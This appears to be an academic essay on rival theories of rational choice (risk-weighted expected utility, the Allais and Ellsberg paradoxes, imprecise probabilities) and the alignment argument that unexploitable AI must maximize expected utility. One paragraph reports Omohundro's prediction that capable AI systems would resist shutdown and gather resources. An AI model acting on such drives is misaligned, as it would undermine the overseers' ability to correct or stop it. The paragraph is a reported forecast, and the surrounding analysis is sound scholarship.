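# Non-expected-utility theories of rational choice and the claim that unexploitable AI agents must maximize expected utility

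## The claim that an unexploitable agent must maximize expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of its outcome, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the largest total. Economists build on the theory and many philosophers defend it, but others in both fields hold that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, or may refuse to settle on one exact probability for an event they know little about.

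The dispute matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Since 2007, writers in the field have argued that an agent that departs from expected utility is exploitable, meaning that a trader who knows its preferences can take its money and give nothing in return. They also argue that highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable, and so will act as expected-utility maximizers whatever their builders intended. If they are right, people can predict something about how AI systems will behave before anyone builds them. But the argument is flawed if an agent can follow a rival theory without being exploitable.

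### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an average payoff of £3, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 (Bales 2023, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*). Someone who needs their last £4 for the bus home might still refuse it. Expected utility theory allows this because it averages utilities, not pounds. If this person assigns a utility of 0 to leaving things as they are, 5 to being £10 richer and −8 to a long walk home in the rain, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.5. This is below 0, so they refuse.

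Decision theorists call such a bet a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. If a lottery L gives outcome o the probability p(o), and u(o) is the utility of o, then

EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

The utilities in the bus-fare example came out of thin air. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get them from something more basic, an agent's preferences between lotteries. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y; if both hold, the agent is indifferent. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise. The axioms are four conditions on these preferences:

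- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A good enough chance of X makes the risk of Z worth taking, and a bad enough chance does not.

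Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, which rules out preferential gaps, where the agent does neither. Gaps are easy to overlook because an agent offered an apple or an orange still has to take one or go without. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tells gaps from indifference by their resistance to small changes. An indifferent agent will take whichever fruit comes with a penny attached, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference after the penny is added. People weighing up two careers often have no preference even after one is made slightly better.

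By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds the standard point that u is unique up to replacing it by au + b, where a > 0, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a machine-checked proof of the theorem in the language Lean 4.

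We can derive utilities from an agent's preferences between lotteries. Suppose the best available outcome is £100 and the worst is nothing, and assign them utilities of 1 and 0. If the agent is indifferent between £40 for sure and a 60% chance of £100, then £40 has a utility of 0.6. Now consider a lottery with an even chance of £40 or nothing. By independence, the agent likes this lottery exactly as much after the £40 is replaced with a 60% chance of £100. The result is a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of £100, which has an expected utility of 0.3. An agent who rejects independence can refuse the replacement, because it may value £40 and a 60% chance of £100 equally on their own but not as part of a gamble.

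The theorem puts no limit on what the agent wants. It also doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, so Bales frames the claim about AI as one about systems that act *as if* they maximized expected utility. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, though Leonard Savage and others later proved similar results for cases like a horse race, where the agent has to supply its own. It involves no trades, losses or choices spread over time, and it doesn't give a reason why anyone should satisfy the axioms.

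### Money pumps

The reason most often given is that agents who violate an axiom lose by doing so. The earliest example dates from 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts to offer a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a $500 cut to him. He also prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in rank. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

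Gustafsson does not find this convincing yet. The agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more does not show a fault in one's preferences. But a candidate who knows the offers in advance can avoid being exploited by the dean. If there are only three offers, he can see that he would pay to go from B back to A at the end, so accepting the second offer would mean finishing with A after paying three bribes. He would rather stop at C, so he pays $20 once for a contract he prefers to his original one and declines the other offers.

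The dean therefore needs a scheme that works on people with foresight, and *Money-Pump Arguments* provides one. Adapted to the contracts, it starts with the dean offering to let the candidate keep A for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B at no charge, and if he refuses again, to exchange A for C at no charge. Accepting any offer ends the process. The candidate knows all this at the start and reasons backward from the last offer. He would accept C there, since he prefers it to A. He would therefore accept B at the second offer, since he prefers it to C. Refusing to pay would thus leave him with B, and he prefers A minus $20 to B. So he pays $20 to keep A, although he could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

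That is a money pump in the strict sense: a series of choices, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. The reasoning relies on separability, the assumption that at each stage the agent considers only what can still happen. Defenders of the rival theories have challenged this assumption.

Gustafsson constructs money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity, so both rely heavily on the money pump for completeness. Gustafsson acknowledges that nobody has found a strict money pump for continuity.

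### From rational agents to advanced AI

The use of this literature to forecast how machines will behave goes back to Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a conference talk about systems that can understand and rewrite themselves. Omohundro saw that nobody can simply assume that a system with a complicated history obeys a list of axioms. He thought it much stronger to show that violating them harms the system. He therefore replaced the axioms with what he called vulnerabilities, which are dispositions that use up time, space, matter or energy with no benefit by the agent's own standards. One of his examples is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so spends its days driving in a circle.

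Omohundro's example of a vulnerability in an animal was a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes such faults only where they come up, and the bird's ancestors had never encountered car bumpers. He argued that a self-improving system would search for its weaknesses before anyone exploited them and remove as many as it could, and that a system with none left would have to be an expected-utility maximizer. He then reasoned that almost any such system, even one built to play chess, would try to protect itself from shutdown and gather resources, since both help with nearly every goal. These further conclusions led people worried about AI risk to take an interest in a theorem from economics.

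Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gave the argument its best-known form. In his version of the cycle, a diner pays a penny to exchange a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then exchanges pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, ending with the original slice and one penny less. He then extends the argument from cycles to any dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so however much she likes oranges, she would have had three more apples if she hadn't traded. Using a consistent exchange rate between the fruits would have prevented this loss.

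In Yudkowsky's view, such cases illustrate a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility. His conclusion is more careful than its reputation suggests. He argues that a sufficiently advanced machine would, by default and at least approximately, look to people like an expected utility maximizer, because they could not catch it in any visible blunder. He concedes in a footnote that the essay's demonstrations are not proofs, only intuitive grounds for thinking that a theorem ought to exist.

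Bales turns all this into an explicit argument with two premises, and his version is the one to keep in mind:

1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms there is an argument showing that an agent who violates it would accept a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.

If both premises are true, advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem it will act as if it maximized expected utility. Bales adds the condition that knowing this about an AI system should help people predict what it will do, which he calls informativeness. The conclusion follows without this condition, but it would be of little use.

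The case for expecting AI systems to avoid exploitation is that developers work very hard to make them competent, uncompetitive systems lose their place in the market, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. If giving money away for nothing is a form of incompetence, these pressures should gradually reduce it. Bales himself thinks the premise that AI systems will avoid exploitation is false, because full immunity probably isn't worth what it would take to achieve.

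The argument is still being made. In a September 2026 survey written to recruit mathematicians to AI safety, Levine asks why anyone should expect agents to maximize expected utility, and starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He then argues that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle, though he says only that competition may, over time, favour agents that fit the model. He also points out that developers commonly train AI agents by scoring their actions with a numerical reward, which is a separate reason to expect something like a utility function, and that the whole account assumes unlimited computing power. His cycle example concerns transitivity, and he gives no comparable argument that competition favours completeness or independence, the axioms that the rival theories reject.

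### Is there a coherence theorem?

Levine calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a coherence theorem, and so do many people in the field. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no coherence theorems exist. What he means is that no theorem shows that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximizer or be liable to choose dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies or exploitation at all, and neither does Savage's. (Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it takes complete and transitive preferences for granted.)

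One example of the confusion he complains of is in *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast. It says the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem demonstrates that others can exploit any agent who does not maximize expected utility, but only money-pump arguments could establish that. The paper nonetheless denies that AI systems would therefore be driven to become maximizers.

Thornley's critics answer that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. Many such results exist. For instance, one can prove that if nobody can extract money from an agent by leading it around a loop of swaps, then its willingness to pay for swaps contains no cycles. Thornley replies that the looser definition doesn't help, because these theorems don't show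 that the agent must maximize expected utility, and nobody has a theorem that derives this from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone.

Whatever the theorems are called, Thornley seems to be right that they assume completeness, and at least one of his critics agrees. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating each axiom leads to a loss, but a reasonable person can reject some of their premises, such as separability. Thornley rejects the money pump for completeness because he thinks an agent with preferential gaps can avoid the loss by following a simple policy.

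### A claim about rationality and a claim about machines

People tend to conflate a normative conclusion with a predictive one. Gustafsson defends the normative claim that a rational agent's preferences must satisfy the axioms, while Omohundro predicts that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

A merely possible money pump matters more to an argument about rationality than to a forecast of how agents will behave. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the principle that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how often people meet someone who would exploit them, and Gustafsson says explicitly that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. A forecast, however, depends mostly on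 how often exploitation happens. A system loses nothing through offers that no one makes, just as Omohundro's bird did well until someone parked a car nearby.

The claim that rational agents must maximize expected utility could be false while the claim that capable AI agents will do so is true, or vice versa. Even if a rival theory is entirely rational, developers could still end up with expected-utility maximizers because of how they train their systems. Capable machines could also violate the expected-utility axioms, as capable people do, even if rationality requires satisfying them.

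The rival theories considered here all keep transitivity but drop completeness or, more often, independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay from March 2026 that attacks the standard argument, lists several theories that relax independence and stresses that an agent without it can still rank its options and choose consistently. Such an agent can score every lottery and pick the one with the highest score, but the score isn't a probability-weighted sum of utilities. The table covers the main cases. Where an agent does not know the probabilities, "independence" refers to the corresponding condition on bets about uncertain events.

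| Theory | How it departs from expected utility | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted expected utility, from the philosopher Lara Buchak | Weights each gain over the worst outcome by a function of the probability of getting at least that much | Independence |
| Rank-dependent utility, from the economist John Quiggin | Distorts cumulative probabilities before averaging the utilities | Independence |
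| Maxmin expected utility, which can produce ambiguity aversion (a preference for bets with known probabilities) | Scores each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability functions | Independence, for bets with unknown probabilities |
| Imprecise probabilities with a unanimity rule | Ranks one option above another only if every probability function in the set does so | Completeness |

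## Risk-weighted expected utility

Bob enjoys a second $50 exactly as much as the first, but he prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice has the same preference because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, uses the pair to show that expected utility theory can represent Bob's preference only by treating him like Alice, as if the second $50 were worth less to him than the first. If his utility rose in proportion to his money, the two options would have equal expected utility and he would be indifferent. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) represents Bob as he describes himself, and Buchak argues that he is perfectly rational.

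### From the worst outcome upwards

Consider a lottery with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, where y has probability p. The usual formula for its expected utility is (1 − p) × u(x) + p × u(y), and a little algebra turns this into

EU = u(x) + p × [u(y) − u(x)].

The agent can count on at least u(x), and on top of that has a chance p of gaining the difference between the two outcomes. Buchak keeps this form but multiplies the possible gain by a function of p:

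REU = u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)].

She calls r the agent's risk function. It must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never decrease as p increases. An agent with r(p) = p maximizes expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a different risk function is r(p) = p². If Bob has this risk function and his utility equals his dollars, the coin flip is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 to him, so he would prefer a sure $30.

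With more than two outcomes, the agent climbs from the worst to the best and weights each step by r of the probability of getting at least that far. Take a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. Bob is certain of $1, has a 1/2 chance of at least $1 more, and has a 1/4 chance of a further $2. The expected utility is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 2, but the REU is 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2 = 1.375. In general, list the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and write Pᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or better. Then

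REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where i runs from 2 to n.

The weight of an outcome therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability. In the coin flip, Bob gives winning a weight of 0.25 and losing a weight of 0.75, although he thinks they are equally likely. Any convex risk function (one that gets steeper as p rises, as p² does) gives extra weight to worse outcomes, while a concave one gives extra weight to better outcomes.

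Quiggin published the formula in 1982, before Buchak developed her theory, under the name "anticipated utility". His theory was among the first rank-dependent theories. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, calls the two theories formally identical, but says that Quiggin wanted to describe how people choose, while Buchak makes a claim about how they may rationally choose. Quiggin also takes the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak proves that if an agent satisfies her axioms, its preferences determine its probabilities and risk function exactly, and its utilities up to the choice of scale.

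### What utilities and probabilities leave open

Buchak and her opponents agree that decision theory is about instrumental rationality, or choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. An agent has to judge how much it values each end, which gives the utilities, and how likely each act is to bring that end about, which gives the probabilities. Buchak argues that the agent must also settle how much of a secure minimum to give up for the possibility of something better. Two people who agree on every utility and probability may still disagree about this. One may think a good chance of a moderate sum best serves the general aim of getting money, while the other prefers a small chance of a fortune.

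Expected utility theory requires everyone to weight a gain in proportion to its probability. Buchak sees no reason why rationality should require this when it allows people to differ in their tastes and beliefs.

Under Buchak's axioms, Bob can't be a pessimist who thinks the coin will land against him whichever way he bets. The axioms require that if an agent would rather have the better prize depend on one event than on another, it keeps that preference whatever the prizes are and whatever else is in the lottery. Bob can satisfy this condition because his beliefs about the coin stay fixed. How much an outcome matters to him depends on whether it is the worst one he could get.

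A more serious reply comes from people who think that utility only describes preferences. They define an agent's utility function as whatever quantity its choices maximize on average, so on their view it makes no sense to say that Bob "really" values each dollar equally. A single choice can't refute them, because the same concave utility function fits both Bob and Alice, so Buchak needs a set of preferences that no utility function fits.

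### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais supplied one in 1953. It can be presented as two separate choices, with payoffs set by a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first is between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The scores in the table use Buchak's own illustration, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

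| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | EU | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No expected-utility maximizer can do both. Set u($0) = 0, since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Someone who prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million must have

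0.10 × u($5M) > 0.11 × u($1M).

Someone who prefers the sure million to the mixed gamble must have u($1M) > 0.89 × u($1M) + 0.10 × u($5M). Subtracting 0.89 × u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M),

which contradicts the first inequality whatever the utilities are.

The REU scores match the choices people make. The 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. The mixed gamble offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, just below the sure million's score of 1. People's choices fit this pattern because raising the probability of a prize from 99% to 100% increases its weight by 0.0199, more than nine times the 0.0021 increase from raising it from 10% to 11%. With this risk function, the pattern appears whenever $5 million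 has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million.

In the experiments that Buchak (2017) describes in *Replies to Commentators*, fewer than half of the subjects chose this way, though philosophers usually say that most people do. In a 1968 study by MacCrimmon, about 40% of the subjects made the Allais choices. He also showed all the subjects two prepared arguments, one for the Allais pattern and one for the choices that fit expected utility, and asked which was more logical. In his first experiment 80% picked the argument for the Allais pattern, and in his second, which presented the arguments differently, 50% did. In a 2003 study by Oliver that used health outcomes, 14 of 38 people showed the pattern. Seven of these gave reasons for both choices: two reasoned roughly as Buchak's theory supposes, two gave reasons that suggest their sense of what counts as a loss had shifted between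 the questions, and three mixed the two. So at least a few people choose this way for Buchak's reason. That doesn't make the reason a good one, but it makes the pattern harder to dismiss as a mistake that people would correct on reflection.

### Small bets and large ones

Buchak's second piece of evidence is a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, no matter how wealthy they were. If they maximize expected utility and their utility function for wealth is concave throughout, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large.

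A rough derivation goes as follows. If the last $100 of the person's current wealth is worth 100 units, the next $110 must be worth less than 100 units, because they refuse the small bet. They would refuse it again if they were $110 richer, so the $110 after that is worth less than 10/11 as much, and so on upwards. The sum 100 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) is 1,100, so no gain, however large, is worth more than 1,100 units. Each further $110 of losses removes at least 1.1 times as many units as the one before. Nine of these steps, a loss of $990, remove more than 1,490 units in total.

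Rabin's argument also works when the person refuses the small bet only below some level of wealth. In another of his examples, a person turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. If they maximize expected utility with a concave utility function for money, then at $340,000 they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $4,000 and winning $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so a concave utility function can't fully explain why people avoid small risks.

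A risk function can account for these cases. Suppose an agent's utility equals its dollars and r(0.5) = 0.45. It refuses the bet of $100 against $110, since −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −5.5, but it will risk $1,000 if the possible gain exceeds about $1,222. However, these cases support Buchak less than the Allais choices do, because Rabin suspected that people's caution about small bets is partly due to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, and loss aversion is hard to defend as rational. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) adds that Rabin's theorem presumes objective probabilities, and reworks the problem for agents who have only subjective ones.

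### Only independence is in dispute

An REU maximizer gives every lottery a score, so its preferences are complete and transitive. They are also continuous if the risk function has no jumps. The Allais choices violate the remaining axiom, independence. A 10/11 chance of $5 million scores (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, above the 1 that the agent gives to a sure million. Independence then requires the agent to prefer an 11% chance of playing that gamble, with $1 million otherwise, to the sure million. But that combination is the mixed gamble, which the agent rejects.

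REU maximizers also respect stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of utility, and a higher probability of reaching some level. Easwaran explains why this requires the risk function r to rise everywhere. Each outcome then has positive weight, so improving any outcome raises the lottery's value. If r stayed at 0 until p reached 1, the agent would consider only the worst outcome, and would be indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of the same prize. Easwaran also shows that an agent can give the worst outcome absolute priority and still respect stochastic dominance, provided the decision weights can be infinite.

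Buchak replaces independence with something weaker, which an example makes clearer than the axiom does. Suppose an agent is indifferent between these two coin flips:

- $10 on heads and $150 on tails
- $0 on heads and $170 on tails

Suppose an agent will give up $20 on tails for an extra $10 on heads when a fair coin would otherwise pay $100 on heads and $170 on tails. It refuses the same exchange when tails would pay only $70, because tails is then the worse result. If the agent's utility equals its dollars, expected utility theory forbids these preferences, because it makes the rate of exchange between heads and tails independent of which is worse. Risk-weighted expected utility allows them, for example with r(0.5) = 1/3. Buchak requires a constant rate only among lotteries that rank the events in the same order. She compares this to a view about fairness on which it is all right to take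 $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the other way round.

Critics say that violating independence can cost an agent money over a series of choices, and Buchak's answer depends on how the agent plans ahead. Other objections apply even to an agent that makes only one choice.

### Putting the risk into the outcomes

Someone who takes the mixed gamble and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows they turned down a certain million. If "nothing, with regret" is worse than plain "nothing", the two have different utilities and the contradiction in the Allais choices disappears. Defenders of expected utility have made this argument for decades. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports that it may make expected utility theory trivial. If people may redescribe outcomes however they like, any choices can count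 as maximizing expected utility.

In *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2014) gives a version that avoids this. He assigns a utility to each outcome together with the lottery that produced it. He sets this utility by a strict rule, which divides the outcome's weight in the REU formula by the outcome's probability and multiplies the original utility by the result. The probabilities then cancel in the expected utility calculation, so the total equals the REU. He also thinks it natural to care about how an outcome came about. For example, most people would think a prisoner's death worse if they had fired the shot themselves.

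In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's calculation works but denies that the rescaled numbers it uses are utilities. Take a lottery whose outcomes have utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For an agent with r(p) = p², Pettigrew multiplies the utilities by 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 respectively. The expected value of the resulting numbers is 4.14, the same as the lottery's risk-weighted expected utility. But the agent's preferences stay the same if we move the zero point by subtracting 3 or 5 from every original utility.

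| Original utilities (worst, middle, best) | Pettigrew's utilities |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 |

In the first row the best outcome has the lowest of the new utilities, and in the last row it has the highest. If the agent has a definite ranking of these redescribed outcomes, the new utilities can't represent it. This seems to me a decisive reply to the claim that the agent was maximizing expected utility all along. Even if this reply failed, the redescribed agent would still make the Allais choices, and we would still need to know its risk function to predict its behaviour. Calling it an expected-utility maximizer would therefore not meet Bales's condition that the claim about AI be informative.

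In *Buchak on risk and rationality II*, Pettigrew further defends expected utility by arguing that people should prefer whichever act they estimate to have more utility, and that a good estimate is an expectation. Buchak illustrates the argument with three options: a bet that pays 100 units of utility on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, and a sure 50. An expected-utility maximizer values each at 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values the bets at 25 each and the sure thing at 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other 0. The maximizer's squared errors therefore always add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, and the other agent's to 5,625 + 625 = 6,250, so the other agent's estimates are worse overall.

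Buchak replies that an act's score ranks it as a means to the agent's ends and isn't an estimate of how things will turn out. A cautious agent also has no reason to treat all errors alike, since it cares more about being right when things go badly. It doesn't choose a dominated act either, because it takes the sure 50, which no other option beats in every case. She concedes that her theory gives up the attractive idea that a rational agent is just trying to estimate the values of its acts accurately.

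### Breaking a decision into parts

People deciding whether to take a job group together the ways the next ten years might go and give each group a rough value, rather than listing every possibility. An expected-utility maximizer can safely simplify a decision this way, because replacing part of a lottery with its expected utility never changes the lottery's overall expected utility. Rachael Briggs objected that REU maximizers can't safely use this method.

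Thoma and Weisberg (2017) give a simple case in *Risk writ large*. A lottery has outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3, and the agent has r(p) = p². The REU is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. If the agent instead treats the two lower outcomes as a single outcome, that outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an REU of 1/4 on its own. The lottery then becomes a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, and its REU falls to 4/9, although only its description has changed.

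Buchak answers that some ways of lumping outcomes still work. If the outcomes in a lump are next to each other in the ranking, a single value can stand in for them. Here that value is 3/8 instead of 1/4, and it remains 3/8 even if the best outcome improves from 2 to 10. But it depends on the probability of the best outcome, so the agent can't calculate it from the lump alone. Briggs's example was a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so the agent can consider the cursed cases separately. It can't do the same for the cases with a topping, which include some of the best outcomes and some of the worst. Buchak suggests that sensible people would think about the problem this way anyway. That may be true, but many real decisions don't divide neatly into better and worse groups of outcomes, and Briggs's objection still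 applies to those.

### Is a sure million a sure thing?

Thoma and Weisberg use this sensitivity to description to challenge Buchak's main piece of evidence. Because lumping outcomes together can change the theory's answer, Buchak holds that one must apply the theory to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. But $1 million is not a final outcome, since the winner may fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or have a wonderful life. The "sure" million is therefore itself a gamble over how life turns out.

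To see what difference this makes, they replaced each sum of money with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on Buchak's values of 0, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the sure million now scores about 0.887 and the mixed gamble about 0.900. The sure million has lost its advantage because it no longer removes all risk. The 10% chance of $5 million still beats the 11% chance of $1 million, scoring −0.073 against −0.079. The agent therefore chooses the gamble that could pay $5 million both times, as an expected-utility maximizer with these utilities would, and the Allais pattern disappears.

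Making the agent more cautious doesn't solve the problem. Thoma and Weisberg tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ and found that, as x rises, the agent loses the second preference before it gains the first, so no value of x gives both. If the standard deviation of the agent's prospects is only 0.1, values from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work. But such an agent must put the chance that bad luck will lose it as much utility as a million dollars provides below 1 in 10²⁰. Thoma and Weisberg also consider p² already extreme. An agent with that risk function whose utility equals its dollars turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $299.

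One of Buchak's two answers is that the model is unrealistic. For most people, $5 million is probably worth less than twice as much as $1 million, and $1 million mostly protects against the worst outcomes, so the curve for $1 million should have a long tail on the low side only. With a utility ratio of 1.3 to 1 and strongly lopsided curves, she recovers the Allais pattern for r(p) = p² and a spread of up to 0.17. The agent then has about a 0.3% chance of ending up in the lower half of the range between 0 and 1 despite winning the million, which is easier to believe. She admits that this is speculative, since nobody knows how people who make the Allais choices picture their futures. Thoma and Weisberg searched only one family of risk functions.

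Buchak's other answer is that people take thought experiments at face value. When asked about a sure million, they treat it as a guaranteed good, and on that assumption their reasoning is sound and REU captures it. If they were really facing a gamble over whole lives, they would be misapplying that reasoning, and the theory wouldn't be at fault for not endorsing their choice. I think this answer preserves the Allais choices as an argument that expected utility theory leaves something out, but someone who receives the offer in real life may not be justified in taking the sure million on Buchak's grounds.

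As Thoma and Weisberg point out, Buchak accepts that, under some plausible assumptions, expected-utility and REU maximizers make much the same choices once they account for all their background uncertainty. The two theories differ most clearly when an option really does guarantee its outcome, as it can in a laboratory or a game.

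## Imprecise probabilities and aversion to ambiguity

Buchak's agents assign every event an exact probability and differ from expected-utility maximizers only in how they use these probabilities. Other theories start from situations where the agent has no exact probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) described the choices that research on the subject still centers on.

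An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent faces two separate choices between bets that pay $100 or nothing:

- "Red" wins if the ball is red, and "black" wins if it is black.
- "Not black" wins if the ball is red or yellow, and "not red" wins if it is black or yellow.

Many people prefer a bet on "red" to a bet on "black", and a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not black". These choices show ambiguity aversion, because people know that "red" has a 1/3 chance of winning and "not red" a 2/3 chance, while the chance of drawing a black ball could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

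No single probability function fits these preferences. Preferring "red" to "black" because it is more likely to win requires p(red) > p(black), but preferring "not red" to "not black" for the same reason requires 1 − p(red) > 1 − p(black), and so p(red) < p(black). Changing the utility function doesn't remove the conflict, because all four bets have the same two prizes. Adding Buchak's risk function doesn't remove it either, because the function rises with the probability of winning, so an agent who follows her theory also prefers whichever bet it thinks likelier to win.

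Ellsberg stressed that these choices are deliberate and orderly. He presented them to some of the leading theorists of the day, and several, including Savage himself, violated Savage's axioms and stood by their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern appears reliably in experiments, though some experiments suggest it is less common than people usually suppose. A minority prefer the unknown probabilities in both choices, and no single probability function fits those preferences either.

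### Beliefs as a set of probabilities

A set of probability functions can represent what the agent knows about the urn. If λ is the probability of black, then red has probability 1/3 and yellow has 2/3 − λ, and the set contains one such function for each λ from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee whose members each have exact probabilities but disagree. The set holds more information than a list of the range of probabilities for each color. The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every function, so they can't both be 0.

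If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, each bet's expected utility equals its probability of winning.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | λ | 0 | 2/3 |
| Not black | 1 − λ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Not red | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

To choose between bets whose values vary, the agent needs a further rule.

### Rules that rank every option

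Maxmin expected utility, also called Gamma-maximin, scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the set of probability functions. The bet on "red" scores 1/3, "black" 0, "not black" 1/3 and "not red" 2/3, so the agent prefers "red" to "black" and "not red" to "not black", as many people do.

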